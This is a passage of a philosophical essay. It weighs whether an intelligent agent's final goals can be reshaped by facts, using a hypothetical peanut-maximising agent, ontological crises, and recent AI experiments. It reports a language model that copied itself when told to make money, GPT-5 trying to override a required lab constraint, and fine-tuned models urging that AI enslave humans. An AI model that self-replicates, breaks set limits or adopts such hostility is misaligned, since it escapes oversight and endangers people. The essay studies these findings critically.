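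Quinn objects to the further claim that the agent has a reason to spread gypsum because it would raise the yield. If he is right, the agronomist's report only explains why the agent spreads the gypsum, as a map reference explains where a guided missile lands. Scientists would still have ranked the agent's means, but they wouldn't have justified its using any of them.

Pressing this objection makes it harder to believe that understanding would change the goal. People who expect the peanut agent to recognize its mistake picture it as something like a person, who asks what is worth doing and responds to the answer, but Quinn's radio man doesn't ask that question. The more the agent resembles him, the less justified we are in calling it a reasoner that has overlooked something, and the less likely it is that an argument about value would change its goal.

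The agronomist is in a different position because she does ask for reasons. If the agent's drive gives it no reasons, she can't defend her work by saying that she helps a client do what it has reason to do. She could mention her fee or the people who will eat the peanuts. But if the next trial would help the agent drain the village's wells, she would have to decide whether those were reason enough to run it.

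## The view that facts can reshape a goal without choosing it

The agronomist deciding whether to run another trial could first find out how its results would affect the village. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people learn what an end is worth by asking questions like this. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that what people learn about the means can change what they want, and he rejected the idea that a person first settles what to want and then asks a scientist how to get it.

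### Burning down houses to roast pigs

Dewey distinguished prizing something, which is liking it and being inclined to pursue it, from appraising it, which is asking whether it is worth pursuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream without thinking about it until she notices it gives her stomach aches. She considers giving it up, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind, and decides the lactose-free kind is best. For Dewey, her judgement amounts to a prediction that she will value the results of eating it, which she can test by eating some.

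A follower of Hume would say that she all along wanted a pleasant taste and no pain, and has only found a better means. Dewey thought this misdescribes how means and ends are related, and he used a comic essay by Charles Lamb to show why.

In *Upon Roast Pig*, Lamb pretends to be reporting a Chinese manuscript about the discovery of roasting. Food Canon's *You don't need to burn a whole house down to roast a pig* (2013) retells the plot. A boy called Bo-bo accidentally starts a fire that kills his father's pigs. He touches one, burns his fingers, licks them, and tastes crackling for the first time. His father is horrified until he tries some too. After that, the family's house often catches fire, apparently because they are setting the fires to roast more pigs.

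The family gets exactly what it wants each time it burns down a house to roast a pig. Dewey argued that this method would not be absurd if the worth of roast pork had nothing to do with how people got it. It looks absurd only when we compare it with other ways of cooking a pig.

So far, this shows only that the family needs a better way to roast pork, such as an oven. But suppose the only way to roast pork were to burn down the house. Bo-bo's father could then have pork only by losing his home. He might want pork very much before spending a winter without a roof, and much less afterwards. Weber had already said that scientists could tell people what they would lose by pursuing an end. Dewey added that people who take those losses seriously may come to want a different end.

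Dewey called a desire reasonable if someone had formed it in the light of "existing liabilities and potential resources", and unreasonable if it had arisen casually. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who had fled Nazi Germany, objected in a review of the book that the desires behind fascism could pass this test, because the fascists had weighed their means and circumstances with frightening care.

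In the book, Dewey answered that people who looked into the history of their values would sometimes find that a small class had promoted them to protect its own privileges, and would then revise them. Marcuse found this too hopeful, because many ordinary people had wanted cruelty or had wanted to avoid the burden of deciding for themselves. He concluded that Dewey was relying on a preference for liberty that came before any test. This is a serious objection to the claim that inquiry will lead everyone to good ends, but a weaker objection to the more modest claim that inquiry can change the ends of the people who carry it out.

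### Brown's neuroscientist

In *Science and Moral Imagination*, the philosopher Matthew Brown (2020) develops Dewey's view into an account of value judgement as a form of empirical inquiry. He says people need to make value judgements when they can no longer decide what to do from the values they have. Those values may conflict, be too vague to act on, fail to cover a new situation, or lead to something the person regrets.

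His main example is an imaginary neuroscientist who experiments on mice and rats. Her results have persuaded her that the animals think and feel more than she had assumed, and she begins to doubt that she should keep killing them at the end of each study. She collects facts about what the animals need, how much her research is likely to help patients, and how she feels about each procedure. Then she forms a hypothesis about what to do, for instance that she should continue the harmless studies but find homes for the animals afterwards, and do harmful research only when it is likely to bring a large benefit.

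Brown describes two ways for her to test this hypothesis. She can imagine in detail what working under the new rules would be like, or try them out for a while. He calls her judgement warranted if she has investigated well, and true if it resolves the problem in a lasting way.

Feelings can count as evidence in such an inquiry. Brown draws here on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who says that people who find a hobby boring take their boredom as evidence that it isn't worthwhile, at least for them. Anderson thinks they are right to do so, partly because a feeling can conflict with the value it is used to test. For example, someone can be sure that she will love sailing and then find it boring.

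A pill that removed all the neuroscientist's concern for animals would also resolve her problem for good. Brown could answer that if she first imagined taking it, the idea would appal her, but that is because she still cares about the rats. She has to judge each proposal by the concerns she brings to the inquiry. Brown accepts something close to this, saying that any value may come into question but that most of a person's values stay fixed during any one inquiry.

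A Humean could still say that her final goals have not changed, because she always cared about both knowledge and animals and has only learned how much of one she must give up for the other. That is convincing if she already knew how much they mattered relative to each other. But perhaps she had never decided, and her answer to how many rats a new treatment was worth would have changed from week to week. In that case, the facts helped make her goal more definite, but they did not determine it, since a colleague with the same facts could strike a different balance. Brown doesn't expect every such inquiry to have a single best answer.

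### An agent with nothing else to care about

Suppose the peanut agent could dry its crop only by burning down a house every autumn. It would measure the house's value in peanuts, as it did with water. If drying saved 10 tonnes of peanuts and the house was worth 2 tonnes, the agent would burn the house.

Lamb's story is funny because we care about houses as well as dinner. The peanut agent has no second concern that its pursuit of peanuts could harm. It can't find a large harvest boring or regret one. Anderson says that a "nonfanatical valuer" treats even her judgements about what has intrinsic value as open to revision in the light of experience. By that standard the peanut agent is a fanatic, although it never ignores evidence, because no experience it can have could count against valuing peanuts. It can still learn from experience that a particular field was a mistake.

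Giving an agent a second concern would not by itself let facts reshape its goal. An agent that cared about peanuts and wells, and always counted one well as worth exactly 3 tonnes of peanuts, would only have to do the arithmetic. Dewey's method works best on agents that, like humans, care about many things and have not decided in advance how much of one to give up for another.

The peanut agent has none of the conflicts and regrets that prompt Brown's inquiries. But its goal may still be too vague to act on, or may not cover something new.

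### What "maximise peanuts" leaves open

One question is whether to count all the peanuts ever grown or the peanuts in existence at one time. A third possibility is to count how long each peanut lasts, so that a tonne that keeps for five years scores 5 tonne-years. Suppose the agent cares only about the next ten years, harvests at the start of a year, and has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Ever grown (tonnes) | Most at one time (tonnes) | Tonne-years |
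|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 100 tonnes a year, which spoil after a year | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Grow 60 tonnes a year and seal them so that they keep | 600 | 600 | 3,300 |
| Clear land for nine years, then grow 700 tonnes | 700 | 700 | 700 |

Each plan is best by one of the measures. A storage specialist may have revealed the problem by discovering how to make peanuts keep, but her knowledge of storage doesn't show which measure to use. The ten-year limit is also a choice. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, describes a similar imaginary agent that makes diamonds. He defines its goal as the total time that carbon atoms spend as part of a diamond, which corresponds to the last column, but he could have defined it differently.

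The goal also leaves open how to treat risk. Suppose the agent can have 1,000 peanuts for certain or an even chance of 2,100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected number, 1,050. But if the agent wants to maximize its chance of having at least 1,000, it should take the certain offer, because the gamble succeeds only half the time.

"More peanuts are better" only ranks outcomes, while a utility function must also specify how much better one is than another. An agent could use the number of peanuts as its utility, as in the soil-test example, or the square root of that number. Both rank more peanuts above fewer. With the square root, however, the certain offer is worth √1,000, or about 31.6, and the gamble only ½ × √2,100, or about 22.9.

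Facts can show how much this choice matters. Suppose the agent starts with no peanuts and has a hundred fields. It can plant them all with a safe variety, which yields 1,000 peanuts per field, or all with a risky one, which yields 2,100 per field if it rains and none in a drought. Each field has a 50% chance of rain.

If the weather in each field is independent, even the agent that uses square roots should plant the risky variety. Good and bad fields will roughly balance out, so the risky variety's expected utility is about 324, compared with 316 for the safe one. But if a drought always hits every field at once, the risky variety's expected utility is only ½ × √210,000, or about 229, so this agent should plant the safe one. The agent that counts peanuts should plant the risky variety in both cases. A climatologist could find out whether droughts hit all the fields together, and so whether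 the two agents should plant different varieties, but she could not show that either agent had the wrong attitude to risk.

An agent with no settled attitude to risk also can't choose one by asking which would produce the most peanuts. Gambling produces more on average, but playing safe gives a better chance of reaching 1,000. The agent would already need an attitude to risk to decide which of these counts as producing more.

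The agent's goal may be complete for the outcomes it can represent, even if our description of the goal is unfinished. If an engineer gave the agent a utility for each of those outcomes, it already has an answer to all these questions, even if nobody has written the answers down in English. But scientific discoveries can change which outcomes the agent can represent.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

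The peanut agent might start with a simple picture of the world in which peanuts are things that grow on plants. Then biologists learn to grow kernels in a vat, and programmers simulate one in perfect detail. The old picture includes neither, so the agent has to decide whether these are peanuts.

Peter de Blanc studied the general form of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. If an agent defines its goal in one ontology and then adopts another, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. One of his examples is an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can't evaluate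 anything until it translates its goal.

His method is for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. A second table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. We can label the old model's tables 0 and the new model's 1. The method then goes as follows:

1. Look for a translation φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old states, and a translation ψ that goes the other way. (De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse.)
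2. Choose them so that each model can stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model does. In symbols, ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same should hold in reverse.
3. Measure each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and make the total as small as possible.
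4. Give each new state *s* the average utility of the old states *r* that it translates into: U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) × U₀(r).

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. His program started with random translations and adjusted them step by step. The best result of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second and fourth places with the old second and third, and split the new middle place almost equally between those two. So the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

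The result would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places. De Blanc's translation would then give the fourth of the five new places a utility of 1 and the middle place 0.496, though nobody decided that the middle was worth about half as much. In the old corridor, "two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" described the same place. In the new corridor, they describe the middle place and the fourth place. The agent never had to choose between these descriptions before, and it can't learn which one it wanted by measuring the corridor again.

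The method would count a vat-grown kernel as a peanut if it looked, weighed and sprouted the same as any other. It could not distinguish a real kernel from a fake that gave the same readings whatever the agent did to it, even if the agent had wanted real ones. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors.

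### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky's diamond problem is to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if we could run it on a computer of practically unlimited power. He chose diamond because chemists can define it exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so an engineer would not have to explain anything as complicated as human happiness. Paul Christiano commented that he doubted this made the problem much easier.

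The definition evidently first said "three" instead of "four", since a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether "three" was a mistake. Carbon atoms bonded to three others make graphite, so an agent built to the original wording might have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond. Readers could use chemistry to correct the wording because everyone already knew which substance Yudkowsky meant.

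Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes how even the corrected goal could fail. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms and have it count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Experiments then reveal that atoms have nuclei.

This agent can't represent a universe in which carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons. We would expect a sensible agent to conclude that they are, and to carry on making diamonds. This agent's simplest explanation of the experiments is instead that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, where an enormous computer simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to its sensors. It would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and nobody knows what that would lead it to do in our universe.

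The agent's predictions may all be correct, so more experiments won't help. It needs a way to connect its goal to a better model, which Arbital calls "utility rebinding". Arbital adds that the difficulty could arise well before the agent discovers any new physics, since an agent that found a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its memory would have to identify them again in the new representation.

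A commenter on the article objects that the problem comes from writing the definition of diamond into the agent by hand. If the agent had learned what "diamond" meant from examples, it could repeat that learning process after its theory of physics changed. This seems right for ordinary diamonds, but it helps less with cases that the examples don't settle.

Arbital's example is carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that had never heard of neutrons could not have had a view about whether carbon-14 counted. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so he had made the decision in advance. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of deserving the concern we have for people. Zoologists can say how large a chimpanzee's frontal cortex is and whether it uses language, but people would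 still have to decide how much those things matter, which Arbital calls a "value-laden" decision.

### Whether the translation is an empirical matter

Some of the work of translation is plainly scientific. A botanist can find out what the things the agent used to call peanuts have in common, and whether vat-grown kernels share it. She might discover that both have the same genes and proteins. But the old peanuts also all grew underground, on plants, in soil, and listing everything they shared would not show which of those features the agent's goal was about.

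De Blanc's method has the same limit. Once we have accepted his way of measuring mismatch, finding the best translation is a calculation. But he chose to give errors in predicting sensor readings the same weight as errors in predicting the effects of actions, and different weights might produce a different translation. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Psychologists could do this, and their findings would help anyone who wanted an agent to reinterpret its values as people do, but wouldn't show that the peanut agent ought to do so.

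Häggström argued that an agent deciding whether to change its goal has to judge by the goal it already has. That standard can't settle the question here, because the agent can't apply its old goal to the new model without a translation. The agent has a reason to look for a faithful translation, but it may find several that match on every peanut it has encountered and differ on the one in the vat.

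The discussion *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a machine that could learn to carry our concepts into any new model, using only people's answers to objective questions. If doing this correctly requires an understanding of our values, it is unclear where the information about those values came from. One answer in the discussion is that it came from assuming that a concept has a true boundary. A further exchange is about whether such a boundary must cover every case. If it doesn't, a machine could learn from us that a kernel in a shell is a peanut, but there might be nothing to learn about whether a simulated one is.

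Arbital recommends that an agent should ask its programmers which reading of its goal is right instead of averaging over rival readings, especially when the readings favour different plans. Suppose that, for the same money, the peanut agent could grow a million kernels or simulate a billion, and that it gave a 1% probability to the view that simulated kernels count. If it averaged, the simulation would have an expected value of 10 million peanuts, so the agent would stop farming, although it was 99% sure that it was producing no peanuts.

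Asking the programmers may bring back the original problem, since the agent also has to recognise them after its model of the world has changed. Even if it finds them, they may never have thought about simulated kernels. They could look up their old notes and consult a botanist, but after that they would have to decide for themselves.

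## What actual AI systems show about goals and competence

Many engineers now face a problem like that of the programmers who have to decide whether a simulated kernel is a peanut. Before they can use AI to search for better designs, they must tell it what "better" means, and they often find that they hadn't settled this themselves. Their work is evidence about whether one problem-solving system can serve different goals. Other experiments concern which goals a system gets from training, and arguments from evolution concern which goals would survive competition.

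### A search that takes any score

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs against whatever scoring function its user supplies. It works in a loop:

1. The user provides a starting program, which can be crude, and a function *h* that gives any solution one or more scores, where higher is better.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its store, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt.
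3. A large language model (LLM) proposes a change to the code.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores the result with *h*.
5. It stores the program with its score and starts again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, where the user's function *h* determines which programs are fittest. If the user wants the largest network with some property, *h* checks that a network has the property and returns its size. For a user who wanted as many peanuts as possible, *h* could simulate a farm and return the crop in tonnes. Putting a minus sign in front of that number would make the system search for the fewest peanuts, without changing anything else.

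Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. At Google, it found a better way to schedule jobs in data centres and sped up the training of the language model it relies on.

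AlphaEvolve also did better when its designers gave it a stronger language model, which they could do without changing *h*. A user could likewise change *h* and keep the same model. This is close to the picture behind the orthogonality thesis, in which intelligence and goals vary independently.

The comparison has limits. The goal must be one a computer can score, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand. Some preferences, such as for a simple program, are hard to write into *h*, so users can have a language model grade programs on them instead. The goal then depends partly on the model's judgement, so the two axes are no longer quite separate.

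In AlphaEvolve, a language model suggests changes and a separate routine selects among the results. This resembles Armstrong's pairing of an Oracle with a simple agent that wants peanuts, although AlphaEvolve doesn't want a high score the way that agent wants peanuts. AlphaEvolve supports the claim that a powerful search can serve many goals, but it is weaker evidence about a single agent with a final goal of its own.

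Choosing the score can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For example, someone who asked for the biggest crop might get a plan that sowed the same field twice in one day, and would then have to add a rule against it. Often the user already knew what a valid answer looked like but hadn't written it down. But people may sometimes learn what they were after by seeing a result, as Dewey expected. In either case, the user revises the goal, while AlphaEvolve works on whatever *h* it has.

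### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

An agronomist has to test soil physically, so her work is closer to an experiment in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the model's only objective was to lower the cost per gram of making a fluorescent test protein.

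Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells. Technicians combine DNA, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so the effect of changing a recipe is hard to predict. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate testing 78 recipes four times. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design, the robots ran it, and the model received the results and designed the next batch.

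Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates of GPT-5's designs, with 29,527 different recipes. (OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives larger totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes.) The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best earlier result of $698. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre, at 3.04 grams against 2.39. The earlier figures come from another team's publication, so this was not a side-by-side trial, although Smith and colleagues used that team's ingredient prices.

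It is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, people improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave the model internet access, data analysis tools, and the other team's paper. Costs then fell sharply, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. GPT-5 had, however, proposed several ingredients that were important in the other team's paper before seeing it. OpenAI notes that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle the reagents and improve the procedures.

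The results also show why someone has to specify the goal. The $422 recipe was the cheapest in small tubes, but it made only 0.29 grams per litre in the 384-well plates that the robots use. A recipe that cost $430 in tubes made 0.72 grams per litre in those plates. A chemist working with tubes should choose the first, but someone running a robotic laboratory would probably prefer the second. Smith and colleagues also tried one of the leading recipes on twelve other proteins and made only six in amounts that a standard test could detect. A recipe that is excellent for one protein may be poor for making proteins in general.

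In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the required amount of a basic ingredient to make room for others, which would have overfilled the wells. This may have been only a mistake. The researchers then added a rule to the software that checked the designs. An agent whose only goal is to raise one number will respect other limits only if breaking them would lower that number or something prevents it from breaking them.

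These are the closest real cases to a peanut agent, since each system ran thousands of trials to improve one or a few numbers, but people chose which numbers to improve. GPT-5 did not come out of training with the goal of making protein cheaper, and nobody tested whether it would work equally hard to make protein more expensive. The two projects support the claim that problem-solving ability can serve goals that come from outside it, as the theorems about world models would lead us to expect. They don't show what a system would pursue if nobody gave it a goal, and the case for making protein cheaper depends on what people hope to do with it.

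### Small lessons that spread

What a model tends to pursue without instructions depends on its training, which can go wrong in surprising ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, some of them saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

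Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for flawed code to teach a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile. The first copy's hostility therefore apparently came from something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, rather than from the habit of writing it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the same effect in much smaller models, using bad medical advice instead of code.

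Bostrom's thesis leaves open which goals training tends to produce and how easily engineers can install the goal they want, and this result bears on both questions. The result also suggests that these models have no separate component for goals that engineers can adjust without affecting anything else. But it would be an overstatement to say that the model had acquired a new final goal, because it gave ordinary answers most of the time, even on questions picked to reveal the problem, whereas the peanut agent always pursues peanuts.

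In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks and checked whether the answers included steps that Bostrom predicted agents with almost any goal would take, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. One model, told to make money, set about copying itself. This is evidence about instrumental goals rather than final ones, because the researchers gave the model the goal of making money.

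The reason for the copying is also unclear. The internet is full of stories about machines that copy themselves to escape control, and a language model learns to continue text as people might have written it. The model could have worked out that a copy would help it make money, or it could have repeated a familiar plot. The difference may matter little for safety, but only the first explanation supports Bostrom's reasoning about why agents with different goals would behave alike.

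### Preferences that become more consistent and more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have anything like a utility function. They drew up a list of 500 outcomes and had various models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for a set of numbers that would account for the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and some random variation σₓ, and the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

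P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that saving a village well has an average utility of 1, gaining a tonne of peanuts has 0.5, and both vary by 1. The model would then choose the well about 64% of the time. If one set of numbers predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

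Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, their utilities became more coherent and more similar to those of other models. If the similarity kept increasing, we might wonder whether intelligent systems were converging on the same values after all.

The growing coherence doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow any goal, and the peanut agent would be more coherent than any of these models. Choices between two listed options may also reveal less than they appear to, because a model that has to pick one will produce a ranking even if it would otherwise have said it didn't care. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied surveys of language models' cultural values and found that the answers changed with the way the researchers presented the questions.

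The similarity between models is more interesting, because it could mean that more capable models are discovering which outcomes are really better. But companies train their models on overlapping collections of human writing, so the similarity could also arise because more capable models learn more accurately what that writing contains.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a simple account of how this could happen. A language model continues a text with words that are likely to come next. Most authors want their readers' approval, so they usually condemn murder and theft in what they publish. If we ask a model to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will probably add "wrong", because people nearly always finish the sentence that way. In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a similar point about kindness, duty and justice. People have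 to pass these ideas on to each generation in words, so a system that learns from those words will come to understand the ideas well.

Both accounts allow that the model understands for itself that murder is wrong, but neither requires it. People also learn their morals largely from others, and a student who first read in a book that slavery was wrong may still understand why. We can't tell from similar answers alone whether two models have understood something or copied it.

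Shared mistakes would be more revealing, just as the same odd error in two essays suggests copying. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it valued a life in the United States less than one in China, and a life in China less than one in Pakistan. Few people would consider this ranking a moral discovery. If other models with similar training had the same pattern, that would suggest that at least some of their agreement came from their data or similar training methods.

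A better test would be to train equally capable models on writings from societies with very different values. If each model kept the values in its training texts, shared data would explain most of the similarity. If they all moved towards the same values as they became more capable, and corrected the same errors in what they had read, the case for insight would be stronger. But their design might also give them a shared bias, so we would still have to judge the reasons they gave.

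Betley and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that GPT-4o's moral views did not come from insight. If the model had opposed slavery because it understood what was wrong with it, we might not expect training on 6,000 pieces of bad code to make it recommend enslaving people. However, further training can also make a model give wrong answers to sums, and that doesn't show that arithmetic is only a matter of what people write.

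The experiment is a bigger problem for Heylighen's confidence that language models will give ethical answers by default. He says that a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclips would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training, except possibly commentaries on Bostrom's example, would make that plausible. But Betley and colleagues show that a small amount of further training can change which continuations are plausible, and the model in He and colleagues' test may have drawn on such commentaries.

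### Whether intelligence needs many values

Heylighen also argues that knowledge and values can't be separated in any intelligence that works in the real world. He starts with organisms, which die if they stop maintaining themselves. Natural selection has therefore given them internal mechanisms that reject bad actions before those actions can kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. These mechanisms also direct what an animal notices and learns, so it sees food and danger and largely ignores the rest. In his view, intelligence and values evolved together and serve the same end.

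He thinks artificial systems need something similar because no agent can examine every possibility. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would have to consider roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. People avoid this problem by using their many values to judge what is relevant, and language models avoid it because they have learned those values from human writing. An agent that judged everything by its effect on peanuts would have lost these filters and would never finish deliberating.

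His chess example suggests a reply. Chess programs beat every human player, and they aim only to win. They are good at estimating which positions are promising, so they don't have to check 10⁸⁸ sequences. The peanut agent could similarly learn that rainfall usually matters to the crop and football results usually don't. The value it gave water was a local value of the kind Heylighen has in mind, but the agent had worked it out from the number of peanuts. It needs many instrumental values to act sensibly, but that doesn't mean that it needs more than one final value.

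AlphaEvolve partly supports each side. It can search a vast space of programs without trying them all because its language model has learned from human programmers which changes are worth trying. But it leaves out most other human concerns, and in the simplest cases the user's score alone determines which programs count as better.

Heylighen could answer that chess and programming are closed worlds, where the rules stay fixed and a computer can check the result. He accepts that more computing power helps greatly with such problems, but expects it to help much less with societies, markets and the weather. The protein experiment took place in a real laboratory, but GPT-5 chose from a list of available ingredients and received a clear measurement of the result. No system described here has run a farm for thirty years among droughts and hostile neighbours, so we do not know how well an agent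 with a single goal would cope.

If Heylighen were right about this, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be hard to defend, because having only one final goal would itself make an agent less competent. The history of organisms doesn't undermine the weaker claim that a clever peanut agent is possible, because traits that evolved together can still be built separately. Birds evolved wings and feathers together, but engineers built aircraft with wings and no feathers. Heylighen's argument about search would undermine the weaker claim only if an agent with one final goal couldn't have good shortcuts, and the chess programs show that it can.

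### Which goals would win a competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, denies that a goal like maximising paperclips would be likely to last in agents that improve themselves and compete with others. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible in principle, and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality.

The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent, eventually become final goals. An agent devoted to paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes, and it must resist improvements that would alter its goal. A rival that aims only to become more capable doesn't have this burden. Even if the burden is small, the rival should eventually outcompete the paperclip agent.

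Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a peanut agent and a rival start with equal resources. The rival's resources grow by 10% a year, and the peanut agent's grow by 9% because it spends a little effort keeping its goal intact. After *t* years, the peanut agent will have (1.09/1.10)ᵗ times as much as its rival, so it will hold about 29% of their combined resources after 100 years and about 1% after 500.

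The calculation also shows that the argument works only if the competition lasts a long time and keeping the goal always puts the agent at some disadvantage. The peanut agent's resources grow throughout, so it disappears only if the rival can take what it has. If it had defeated all its rivals in the first century, the disadvantage would hardly have mattered. The essay recognises this as its most serious difficulty, and answers that even an agent with no rivals would need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for the unexpected. That seems right, but an agent could become more intelligent for those purposes and still have peanuts as its final goal.

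Selection doesn't always favour intelligence either. One commenter on the essay points out that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings. Small programs that copied themselves using few resources and changed quickly might defeat a few very clever ones by being fast, numerous and varied.

Millidge's talk describes another possible outcome. Plankton compete fiercely for light in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it. He argues that competition also produced kindness and the wish to punish cheats, because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. AI systems might develop similar values if they had roughly equal power, met repeatedly, remembered each other's behavior, and could gain from trade.

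Millidge accepts that this would fail for a system that was stronger than all the others together or could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it. Carrier's argument had the same weakness. Millidge adds that a system that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only staplers would have less to trade with each other than two people with many interests usually do. The peanut agent might therefore be unlikely to learn kindness through competition.

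Arguments from selection can support predictions of agents that value intelligence, swarms of simple programs, or systems that value cooperation. Which outcome is most plausible depends on the environment, and none of the experiments on language models or laboratory robots put self-improving agents into a long competition. Researchers could test the LessWrong essay's claim, because the essay describes evidence that would count against it, such as agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that sought intelligence in complex environments.

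None of these arguments counts against the claim that a superintelligent peanut agent is possible. A design can be possible even if it would lose to other designs, as Miller and colleagues accepted about their own examples. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the claim about possibility and then write as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice. This criticism is fair, and arguments about selection do bear on that stronger claim.

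Even if one goal clearly won out, that would not make it right, because selection favours whatever helps an agent last and spread, and a goal can do that without being worth having. Some philosophers go further and argue that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines them. Dale and Saad discuss these arguments in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. If people favour their own group only because doing so helped their ancestors have more surviving children, learning this gives them a reason to doubt the preference. Similarly, if every surviving AI system valued intelligence above everything else because the others had died out, their survival would be no evidence that intelligence was more valuable than other things.
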